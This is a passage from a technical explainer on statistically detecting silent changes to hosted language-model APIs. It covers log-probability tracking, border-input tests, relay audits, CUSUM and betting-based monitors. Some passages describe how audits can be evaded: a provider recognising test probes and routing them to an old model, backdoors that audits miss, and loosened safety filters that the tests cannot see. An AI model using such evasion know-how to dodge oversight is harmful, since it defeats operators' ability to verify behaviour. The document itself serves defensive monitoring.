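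The test can also compare an API's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model instead of the API's own earlier outputs. In summer 2024 the team compared 31 endpoints, each one model as served by one company, with the Llama weights that Meta had published. Eleven differed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The team disclosed this connection in the paper and said that no provider saw the results before release.

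*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another test of this kind, but the auditor must have an authentic local copy of the model, so the test cannot be used on closed models. An operator who uses a closed model has to compare the service's current responses with its earlier ones or with those of the official API.

### Averaging the probabilities of one token

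*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which appeared in December 2025 and then at the ICLR conference in 2026, needs grey-box access. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests because of rounding and batching, so the method compares averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities.
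2. Repeat this to build up a batch, for example of ten replies.
3. If a token is missing from a reply's list, give it the lowest value in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over the batch.
5. Do the same for a later batch, and take the average absolute difference across all the tokens.
6. Use a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the result.

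Suppose one token averages −0.70 in the first batch and −0.74 in the second, and another averages −1.20 and −1.10. The absolute differences are 0.04 and 0.10, so the test statistic is their mean, 0.07.

A one-letter prompt works because most changes to a model affect nearly all of its weights. Longer prompts of up to 33 tokens improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. Access to log probabilities is the larger restriction. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned them, including those serving xAI's models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series.

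The $0.14 a year mentioned earlier pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices, so a batch of ten takes ten hours to collect. Collecting a full batch every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

### The TinyChange benchmark

A test that detects when a provider swaps one model for another may miss a small update. To measure sensitivity, the same team built TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. Some copies got 1 to 512 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on real chat conversations. Others were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The rest had a share of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights.

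The benchmark rates each method by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, log probability tracking scored 0.915 and model equality testing 0.670. A repeated test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878. Its uncertainty range overlaps that of log probability tracking, but it cost over 2,000 times as much.

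The gap between methods was clearest when the team deleted weights. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of the weights deleted, while the algebra questions required about 6% and model equality testing required half. Changes made with LoRA were hard to detect with any of the methods. One LoRA step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

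These AUC scores do not set an alarm threshold, so an operator cannot use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect in a year. They also cover only altered weights, the change made in every TinyChange copy, whereas many of the incidents described earlier came from system prompts, filters or routing.

### Prompts that sit on a knife edge

Most endpoints return no log probabilities. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), published in February 2026 and presented at ICML that year. B3IT searches for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

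Low temperature makes these prompts extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. A model gives each token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, so a small T magnifies any gap between scores. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, and an operator would need about 600,000 answers in each round to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough.

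The mathematics also explains why ordinary prompts don't work. With two candidate tokens, the paper's squared signal-to-noise ratio for one answer reduces to p(1 − p)(δ/T)², where p is the probability of one token, δ is how far the update moves the gap between the tokens' scores, and T is the temperature. For tied tokens, p(1 − p) is one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero and the model gives the same answer before and after a small update.

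Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision and batching noise produce many of them. The same instability makes a single refusal test unreliable even at temperature zero, but it is useful for detecting whether the model has changed.

To set up the method, the operator sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one distinct answer, which are called border inputs. The operator then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. For each later check, the operator sends the same five prompts three times each and measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the reference.

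A single border input would give too many false alarms. If its two answers are equally likely, three draws all match 25% of the time even when the model has not changed. If the draws are independent, all five prompts give matching draws in the same check only about 0.1% of the time, but this is the typical pattern after an update breaks the ties. Hourly checks would still produce around nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to confirm the result with a second check.

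On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 at that price, and reaching 0.88 cost $67. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning.

The method works only if the operator can find border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints, all of them cheap (at most $0.50 per million tokens on average). The method is harder to apply to reasoning models, because the first output token belongs to the reasoning, which some services hide. In their conference abstract, Chauvin and colleagues describe border inputs as easy to find on the non-reasoning endpoints they tested. A customer of an expensive reasoning model should therefore check whether the method works on that model before relying on it.

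### Fingerprints that collect evidence over time

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (March 2026), Leshin, Shah and colleagues use the same prompts for every model, so an operator does not need to search for new ones after each change. A fingerprint consists of 800 requests with answers of a few tokens each. Software converts every answer to a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt, the method compares the distances between old and new answers with the distances among the old answers and among the new ones, then adds up the results.

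The system compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline and computes a p-value. It combines these p-values over time, so weak evidence from several fingerprints can trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

The team tested five kinds of change on a model it hosted. The system detected a different model family, a version upgrade, new serving software and compression at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The team tested only one example of each kind, so the results show that the method can work but don't give a reliable estimate of its power or false alarm rate.

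On live services, the results for one model, Kimi K2, varied greatly by host. In November 2025, the endpoint run by its maker, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint did. DeepInfra's customers could infer from such frequent alarms that the service is variable, but would find it hard to pick out a real update. In December, the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

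### Auditing a relay

Some customers reach a model through a relay, a company that resells access and forwards each request. A relay can save money by forwarding requests to a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial relays that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three such services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Harmfulness scores also differed unpredictably from the official model's, with some lower and others nearly double. An operator who measures refusals through such a relay might therefore be measuring a different model from the one they requested.

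*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a cheap audit that tests whether a relay serves the model it claims to. The audit uses five prompts that each ask for a random choice from a short list, such as a number, letter or colour. Models choose some options more often than others, and these frequencies differ between models. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per prompt from the official service once, then 50 per prompt from the relay at each audit. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both services behaved alike, gives a p-value for each prompt.

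The audit combines the five p-values with a formula that gives heavy weight to very small ones. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005, whereas the plain average is 0.4. One prompt that reveals a difference between the two models is therefore enough to detect a change, even when they answer the other four alike.

Miao and colleagues tested their audit on all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 current models as another. For the four models they studied in more detail, the audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time at the 5% significance level. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. When they kept the model the same, adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the temperature often triggered an alarm, depending on the model. Such alarms are a nuisance for an auditor who wants to accuse a relay of fraud, but an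 operator monitoring for drift would also want to know about a changed system prompt.

The same data can be used to estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute model. In simulations with an even split, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. Repeating the estimate during a staged rollout could show how the new version's share of traffic grows. The estimate requires a fingerprint of the new version by itself, which a customer rarely has during the rollout.

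*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers and covers 165 models. With about 120 queries, it can be set so that false matches and false rejections each occur 10.6% of the time. That may be good enough for a first check of an unfamiliar relay, but at that setting a daily check on an unchanged model would raise about 39 false alarms a year.

| Method | What the operator must see | One check | Measured accuracy | Cost |
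|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 25 prompts, 10 answers each | AUC 0.67 on TinyChange | $146 a year for one answer per prompt each hour |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 one-token answers | AUC 0.915 on TinyChange | $0.14 a year for one answer each hour |
| B3IT | Text | 5 prompts, 3 one-token answers each | AUC 0.9 on the larger TinyChange | $2.20 a year for a full check each hour |
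| Behavioural fingerprints | Text | 800 short answers | 4 of 5 changes caught at the next check | Depends on the model's price |
| Relay audit | Text, plus a trusted copy of the service | 5 prompts, 50 answers each | Over 99.5% correct for 4 models when the whole model is swapped | $26 to $420 a year if run hourly |

### What hourly tracking found on 189 endpoints

Log probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints when its developers used it on real services. They monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses.

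| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

On average, an endpoint changed a little less than once a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the survey covered more of them. But changes were also about four times as frequent at the other providers as at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly sell closed models and account for about a quarter of the observation time and three of the changes. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can change its precision, serving software or hardware, even though the published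 weights stay the same.

The team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These answers neither confirm nor rule out any particular change, so the 37 remain suspected. Two of them are duplicates, since the same change appeared on a free and a paid version of one model. Another looks like a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

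The survey probably missed many small changes. Because the team had nobody to confirm its findings, it raised an alarm only when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The statistic uses natural logarithms, so a value of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the survey used it to look for much larger changes.

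B3IT's field trial gives a higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint a year. The trial was short and used different endpoints and a different alarm rule. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to disclose all such changes and to return log probabilities at least for open-weight models.

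The configurations behind OpenAI's endpoints may have changed despite its result of zero. OpenAI returns a label, system_fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded this label 69,600 times over two months in spring 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. They found between 37 and 223 different labels for each model name, with 37 for the steadiest pinned version. An operator who treated every new label as an update would get constant alarms. Testing the outputs is more useful, but the test has to tolerate the normal rotation between configurations.

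### A changed model is not necessarily a less secure one

All of these methods detect differences in outputs without testing whether those differences matter. Parasail's new hardware triggered an alarm, but there is no reason to think that it weakened any refusals. Because the null hypothesis is exact equality, a test with enough samples will eventually reject it over a trivial difference in rounding. A larger test therefore isn't always better, so the next section covers tests on a chosen behaviour with a stated tolerance.

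The size of a measured difference between two models is a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in how far two services differed in coding accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows one way a large difference can have little effect on accuracy. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was 12%, but most of the switches cancelled out, so the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points.

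Refusals could behave the same way. Suppose an update makes a system comply with 30 harmful probes it used to refuse, and refuse 30 others it used to answer. Attackers can now use 30 requests that used to fail, but the refusal rate is unchanged. A change test would probably still raise an alarm. The operator should then compare the results for each prompt as well as the totals.

A more serious problem is that a change can weaken security without affecting the test. The letter "x" will never set off a filter for biological weapons, so a provider could loosen or remove that filter without changing any log probability for "x". Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update even if the weights are untouched, and most of the tests in this section would miss it. A bare request to the API also omits the operator's own system prompt and tools.

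One remedy is to track a borderline harmful request instead of "x" and watch the probability that the reply opens with a refusal. Using a longer prompt makes little difference to the accuracy of log probability tracking. The operator would still need one such request for each filter it cares about. If a separate filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, the service may return an error without any probabilities, and the operator can instead watch for a switch from errors to answers.

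A provider could hide a change by recognising test requests and sending them to the old model. A stream of one-letter requests for one-token answers is easy to recognise. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend keeping some probes private, rotating them and making them look like ordinary traffic. Providers can also block a method without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, so one-token checks no longer worked by that route.

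A change test works best as a trigger for the full set of security probes. The operator runs the test every hour and sends the probes when it raises an alarm. At the average rate found in the survey, real changes would add less than one round of probes a year. Scheduled rounds are still necessary to check the filters and tools that the change test cannot reach.

### How a recent reference can hide a slope

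The survey compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the 24 just before it, which works well for detecting abrupt changes. For example, an update that moves the average log probability by 3.0 overnight produces a day-to-day difference well above the minimum of 1.0.

The provider could instead introduce the same update over ten days, moving another tenth of the traffic each day. Apart from noise, the average would then change by only 0.3 from one day to the next, which is too little to trigger the alarm. After the rollout, both windows would contain only the new version and the difference would return to zero, so the customer would have no record of the change.

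This alarm misses slower drift for the same reason that a comparison with the week before misses a steady fall in refusals. The survey's other condition makes this worse because it compares each value with the average of the last 100. If steady drift raises the daily differences a little, that average rises too.

The survey's count of 37 therefore covers only large, fast changes. The survey can't show how common gradual drift is, and the long flat stretches in its data are not evidence that none occurred.

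B3IT and the behavioural fingerprints keep a fixed reference until they detect a change, so small shifts can add up in the comparison. The two methods would probably record gradual drift differently. B3IT's border inputs react to the first tiny shift, after which each prompt always returns the same token and reveals little more. Gradual drift would therefore look like a jump at its start, with no indication of how far it went. The fingerprint system would raise an alarm, adopt a new baseline and then raise another alarm, and an operator could mistake these alarms for separate updates. The section on baselines returns to the choice between fixed and moving references.

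None of these studies tested a model that changed a little every day. TinyChange compares an original model with one altered copy at a time, and Leshin and colleagues made a single change and waited. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions CUSUM, a control chart from 1954 that keeps a running total of small deviations, as an alternative worth exploring. Its readings would suit such a chart because they arrive every hour and cost almost nothing.

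## Control charts and sequential tests for jumps and slopes

A weekly monitor has to decide each week whether to raise an alarm. Suppose the bank's chatbot from the earlier example fails on 2% of its probes. With 500 probes a week, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points, or one sigma in control-chart terms. No single alarm rule is best at catching both a sudden jump, such as an update that raises the true rate to 5% overnight, and a gradual rise of, say, 0.1 points a week.

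Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators of language models should monitor refusals and safety with sequential alarms. The general form is an alarm time:

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b}

Z_t is the score measured in week t, W_t is a statistic computed from the scores so far, and a method raises an alarm in the first week that W_t exceeds the threshold b. The methods below differ mainly in how they compute W_t. Statisticians compare them by average run length, the average number of measurements before an alarm. A good method has a long average run length while the model's behaviour is stable and a short one after it changes.

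### A fixed limit

The oldest rule, from Walter Shewhart's work in the 1920s, uses only the latest measurement. With a baseline rate μ₀ and standard error σ, the operator raises an alarm when

x_t > μ₀ + 3σ = 2% + 3 × 0.63 = 3.9%

With 500 probes, this means 20 or more failures in a week. A full Shewhart chart also has a lower limit, which would detect an improvement.

After a jump to 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or 0.97 points. The limit is then about 1.15 standard errors below the new average, so the chart has about an 87% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. The chance that it misses the jump in both of the first two weeks is less than 2%.

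The slope is harder to catch. At 0.1 points a week, the average takes until week 19 to rise the 1.88 points from the baseline to the limit. By then the operator has seen months of mostly high readings, but the rule is applied to each week separately, so earlier readings have no effect. Some factories add rules for patterns, such as seven points in a row above the centre line. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, warns that such rules also greatly increase false alarms.

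The earlier figure of one false alarm in 14 years at three standard errors assumes a bell curve. Counts of rare failures are skewed towards high values, and under the binomial distribution, 20 or more failures occur about once in six years. So an operator should calculate the limit from the binomial distribution when failures are this rare.

### The cumulative sum

E. S. Page's cumulative sum chart of 1954, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week. The operator first converts each rate to sigmas above the baseline, y_t = (x_t − μ₀)/σ, and then updates a running total:

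C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + y_t − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k every week keeps ordinary noise from building up. C_t never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset later bad ones. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5.

A rise of 0.1 points is 0.16 sigma. For the first three weeks of the slope, the excess is smaller than the allowance, so the total stays at zero. The average then builds up as follows:

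| Week | Average failure rate | Sigmas above baseline | After subtracting 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 2.6% | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 2.7% | 1.12 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 2.8% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 2.30 |
| 9 | 2.9% | 1.44 | 0.94 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.60 | 1.10 | 4.34 |
| 11 | 3.1% | 1.76 | 1.26 | 5.60 |

Without noise, the CUSUM would cross its threshold in week 11, eight weeks before the average reaches the fixed limit. It is slower than the fixed limit to detect the jump. A rise from 2% to 5% is 4.8 sigma, so the first week adds about 4.3 to the total, just short of the threshold of 5. Starting from zero, the CUSUM has about a 30% chance of raising an alarm in the first week and about a 96% chance by the end of the second.

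The CUSUM's lead over the fixed limit on the slope is smaller than these averages suggest, because random variation can push a single week past the fixed limit long before the average crosses it. If the probes are independent, the fixed limit will more likely than not have raised an alarm by week 12, and the CUSUM by week 10, so the CUSUM typically detects this slope about two weeks earlier. It also raises fewer false alarms.

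The allowance, k, determines which changes the chart detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator wants to catch. No other chart with the same false alarm rate then detects that shift sooner on average. The usual k of 0.5 targets a one-sigma shift, here a rise from 2% to 2.6%. An operator who cares only about rises of three percentage points could use a larger k, but the chart would then detect smaller rises more slowly.

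When the CUSUM raises an alarm, the operator can also use it to estimate the new rate. The textbook chapter adds σk + σC_t/N to the baseline, where N is the number of weeks since the total C_t was last zero. In the table this gives 2 + 0.31 + 0.44 = 2.75%, although the true rate at the alarm is 3.1%. The formula assumes the rate changed once and then stayed constant, so on a slope it estimates the average rate over the eight weeks.

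After a fix, an operator can restart the total at h/2 instead of zero to detect sooner if the fix did not work. For a one-sigma shift, this head start cuts the average delay from 10.4 measurements to 6.4. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, rising from one in 465 measurements to one in 430.

An international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2021), covers CUSUM procedures both for measurements and for attribute data, which includes counts of failures.

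### Moving averages and adaptive windows

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent weeks more weight without discarding older ones. S. W. Roberts introduced it in 1959. Each week the operator computes

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

starting from the baseline. With λ = 0.2, the latest week gets a weight of 20%, the week before it 16%, and so on. Once the chart has been running for a while, the upper limit is μ₀ + Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)). With L = 2.938, that gives 2 + 2.938 × 0.63 × 0.333, or about 2.61%.

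On the slope, the average of z crosses the limit in week 10, when it reaches 2.64%. In the first week after the jump, the average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6%, almost exactly at the limit, so the chance of an alarm is about even. The next week it is 3.08%. A larger λ makes the chart behave more like a fixed limit, and a smaller λ makes it behave more like a CUSUM.

The textbook chapter gives average run lengths for single, lasting shifts, assuming normally distributed data and both upper and lower limits. The second column converts each shift into a failure rate for the chatbot example.

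| Shift in sigmas | Failure rate | Fixed limit | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 44 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The methods differ most on small shifts that last. A rise to 2.6% can easily go unnoticed for most of a year under the fixed limit, while the CUSUM takes about ten weeks to detect it. For a rise to 5%, the fixed limit is fastest, but only by a fraction of a week. According to the chapter, many users run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side. This needs no extra probes, because both use the same weekly rate, but the false alarms from both charts add up.

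These run lengths also assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the bank estimates it from four weeks of probes, the estimate has a standard error of half a sigma, so about one time in six it will be too low by at least that much. If the true rate is 2.3% and the recorded baseline is 2.0%, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm after about 38 weeks on average instead of 465. The remedy is more baseline data or wider limits. In the chapter's example, which uses 100 baseline readings, L has to rise from 2.94 to 3.38 to give a 90% chance of achieving the intended false alarm rate.

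Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, detects change without a fixed baseline. It keeps a window of recent results, splits it at many different points, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while behaviour is stable, which makes small changes easier to detect, and shrinks after a jump.

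ADWIN suits a program that must keep adapting to its latest data. But like the behavioural fingerprints, it adopts a new baseline after each alarm, which is a drawback on a long slope, so the operator should also keep the original results.

### What goes wrong when an ordinary test is repeated

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that industrial tools for monitoring language models mostly use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of scores, and the Population Stability Index, which compares how results divide among categories. Such a test has its stated false positive rate only if the operator runs it once, on an amount of data chosen in advance.

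If the bank tests each week's results separately at the 5% level, an unchanged chatbot has a 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the bank instead tests all the data gathered so far each week, that chance grows more slowly. With normally distributed data, it is about 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty, and it keeps rising towards 100% because each test is another chance for random variation to trigger an alarm.

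A control chart accounts for repeated testing because its designer sets the threshold to give a chosen average time between false alarms. Calculating that threshold usually requires assumptions about the data, such as that they follow a normal distribution. Tests based on betting can avoid most of these assumptions.

### Tests built on betting

A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the chatbot fails 2% of the time, suspecting that the real figure is 5%. Each failed probe multiplies the money by 5/2, and each passed probe multiplies it by 95/98, or about 0.969. If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 5/2 + 0.98 × 95/98 = 1, so on average the gambler neither gains nor loses.

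By Ville's inequality, the money has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 units if the claim is true. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, whether they check once a year or after every probe. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. If the failure rate has risen to 5%, the money typically grows by about 1.6% per probe and reaches 20 after about 184 probes.

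This bet is poorly suited to long-term monitoring because the gambler typically loses more than 99% of the remaining money each week while the system is unchanged. After ten such weeks, the gambler would need nearly eight weeks at a 5% failure rate to reach 20 units.

*E-detectors* (2022) solves this with a fresh bet at every step. In the weekly version, the operator adds one new unit each week and keeps all the old bets running. With S_t as the multiplier from week t's probes, the total is

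M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × S_t

If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 520, the average time to a false alarm is at least 520 weeks, or ten years. Tracking the single bet with the most money instead of the total gives a CUSUM. For normally distributed data and a suspected shift of δ standard deviations, each week adds δ(y − δ/2) to the logarithm of the money, which is why the best allowance is half the shift.

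The gambler's guess about the new failure rate affects how quickly the alarm comes. A bet on 5% has about a 60% chance of alarming in the first week after the jump, but it makes money only when the failure rate is above 3.3%, so, noise aside, it would not alarm on the slope until week 17. A bet on 3% would alarm on the slope in week 11 but would be slower on the jump. Splitting the money equally between the two bets would trigger an alarm on the slope in week 12 and keep the roughly 60% chance of an alarm in the first week after the jump. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that such mixtures keep the same guarantee on false alarms.

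In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) present software that can change what it bets on as data arrive. It looks for any feature that distinguishes new texts from old ones, including features that a language model suggests, and bets that the next text will show that feature too. The guarantee holds because the software must place each bet before it receives the next text.

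To calculate fair odds, the method needs a sample of texts from before the change. The guarantee becomes exact only as this sample grows very large, but 30 texts were enough in the team's tests. On three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes medical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false alarm rate. An operator could run the method on live traffic to look for changes that no probe covers, although input drift would also trigger alarms.

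### The behavioural shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting directly to the question of whether a model behaves as it used to. They presented the test at the ICLR conference in 2025. It requires only text outputs and a behaviour score, a function that gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. The test works as follows:

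1. Send the same new prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
2. Score both answers, giving b for the baseline and b′ for the current model.
3. Pass both scores through a small neural network, φ, which earlier prompts have trained to tell the two models' scores apart.
4. Multiply the money by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
5. Report a change if the money reaches 20, which limits false positives to 5%. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue.

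The tolerance, ε, sets how much change the operator will accept. The test measures the distance between two models as the largest average gap in φ that a network of this kind can produce. As long as the true distance is no more than ε, dividing by e^ε cancels any expected winnings. Setting ε to zero tests for any change. For pass-or-fail scores, the distance can't exceed the difference between the two failure rates, so a tolerance of 0.01 would always allow the failure rate to change by up to one percentage point.

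In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B that had already been trained to follow instructions safely. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers to weaken its safety training and saved ten checkpoints along the way. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and the behaviour score was a rating from Perspective API, which estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.

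With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further from the original, and Richter and colleagues say it usually needs hundreds. A bank that sends 500 probes a week would take four weeks to send 2,000. When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

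The experiment also included a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. Out of 24 runs per model, this test raised false alarms in two runs (8.3%) on Llama, two on Gemma and none on Mistral. The betting test raised false alarms in one run (4.2%) on Llama and none on the other two models. These results are consistent with the theory, but with so few runs they add little evidence for it.

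To choose a realistic tolerance, the team changed only Llama's sampling settings, such as the temperature, and found that its toxicity scores moved by 0.0038. A version of Llama tuned to refuse less was 0.076 away from the original, twenty times as far. The team then fine-tuned five more versions, each on a different group of ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity. With the tolerance at 0.0038, the test flagged all five in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was more toxic than the one tuned to refuse less.

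Another experiment used translation quality as the score. The team set the tolerance to 0.0072, the effect of adding a few worked examples to Llama's prompt, and compared Llama with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that translates much better. The test detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, adding examples changed Llama's quality about as much as switching to Aya did, so the test should not have raised an alarm, and it raised none in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

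The tolerance ε is hard to set precisely. For two of the weakened Llama checkpoints, the estimated distance kept rising as the network trained on more data, until the data ran out. The same ε may therefore allow more change in a short test than in a long one. Each prompt also takes a little of the gambler's money, so at ε = 0.0038, 500 prompts without winnings leave only 15% of it. An operator who monitors a model for months should therefore restart the test regularly and allow for the extra false alarms this causes.

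A customer of a hosted model can collect and score many of the baseline model's answers in advance, in case the provider withdraws it, and use each answer only once. The audit can also miss changes that appear on very few prompts. Richter and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears.

### Charts on judges and single conversations

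*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a CUSUM chart to monitor the AI judge that scores a clinical AI system. Clinicians check a random sample of cases, and the chart tracks how often they disagree with the judge. The paper recommends a risk-adjusted chart, which compares each result with the result expected for that type of case. Doctors already use such charts to monitor deaths after treatment.

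Risk adjustment would also help an operator who monitors live traffic. In the earlier example, a system refused 95% of blatantly harmful requests and 60% of borderline ones. For borderline requests, the chart adds 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 each time the system complies and subtracts 0.40 each time it refuses. For blatant requests, the figures are 0.95 and 0.05. If the system hasn't changed, the expected contribution of either kind of request is zero, so a surge of borderline requests doesn't create a false trend.

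Other recent studies use the same methods over seconds or minutes. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a learned CUSUM to the tokens of one answer to find where the model starts making things up. Among the cases it catches, it raises the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler method with the same false alarm rate. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies a CUSUM to the unpredictability of a prompt's tokens. Text generated by an attacker's software tends to raise unpredictability over many tokens, while a single odd word raises it only briefly.

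*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows that drift detectors can miss a failure when the score they monitor doesn't track it. Three models did tasks such as tracking budgets and stock over 100 turns. With the full conversation in view, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. Şenol ran CUSUM, EWMA, ADWIN and two other detectors on measures that don't require knowing the correct answer, such as whether the reasoning contradicted itself. None gave a reliable early warning across models, because the answers stayed consistent while they became wrong. One conversation of 100 turns was also too short for these detectors to catch anything but very large drops, though an operator can pool many conversations to get more data.

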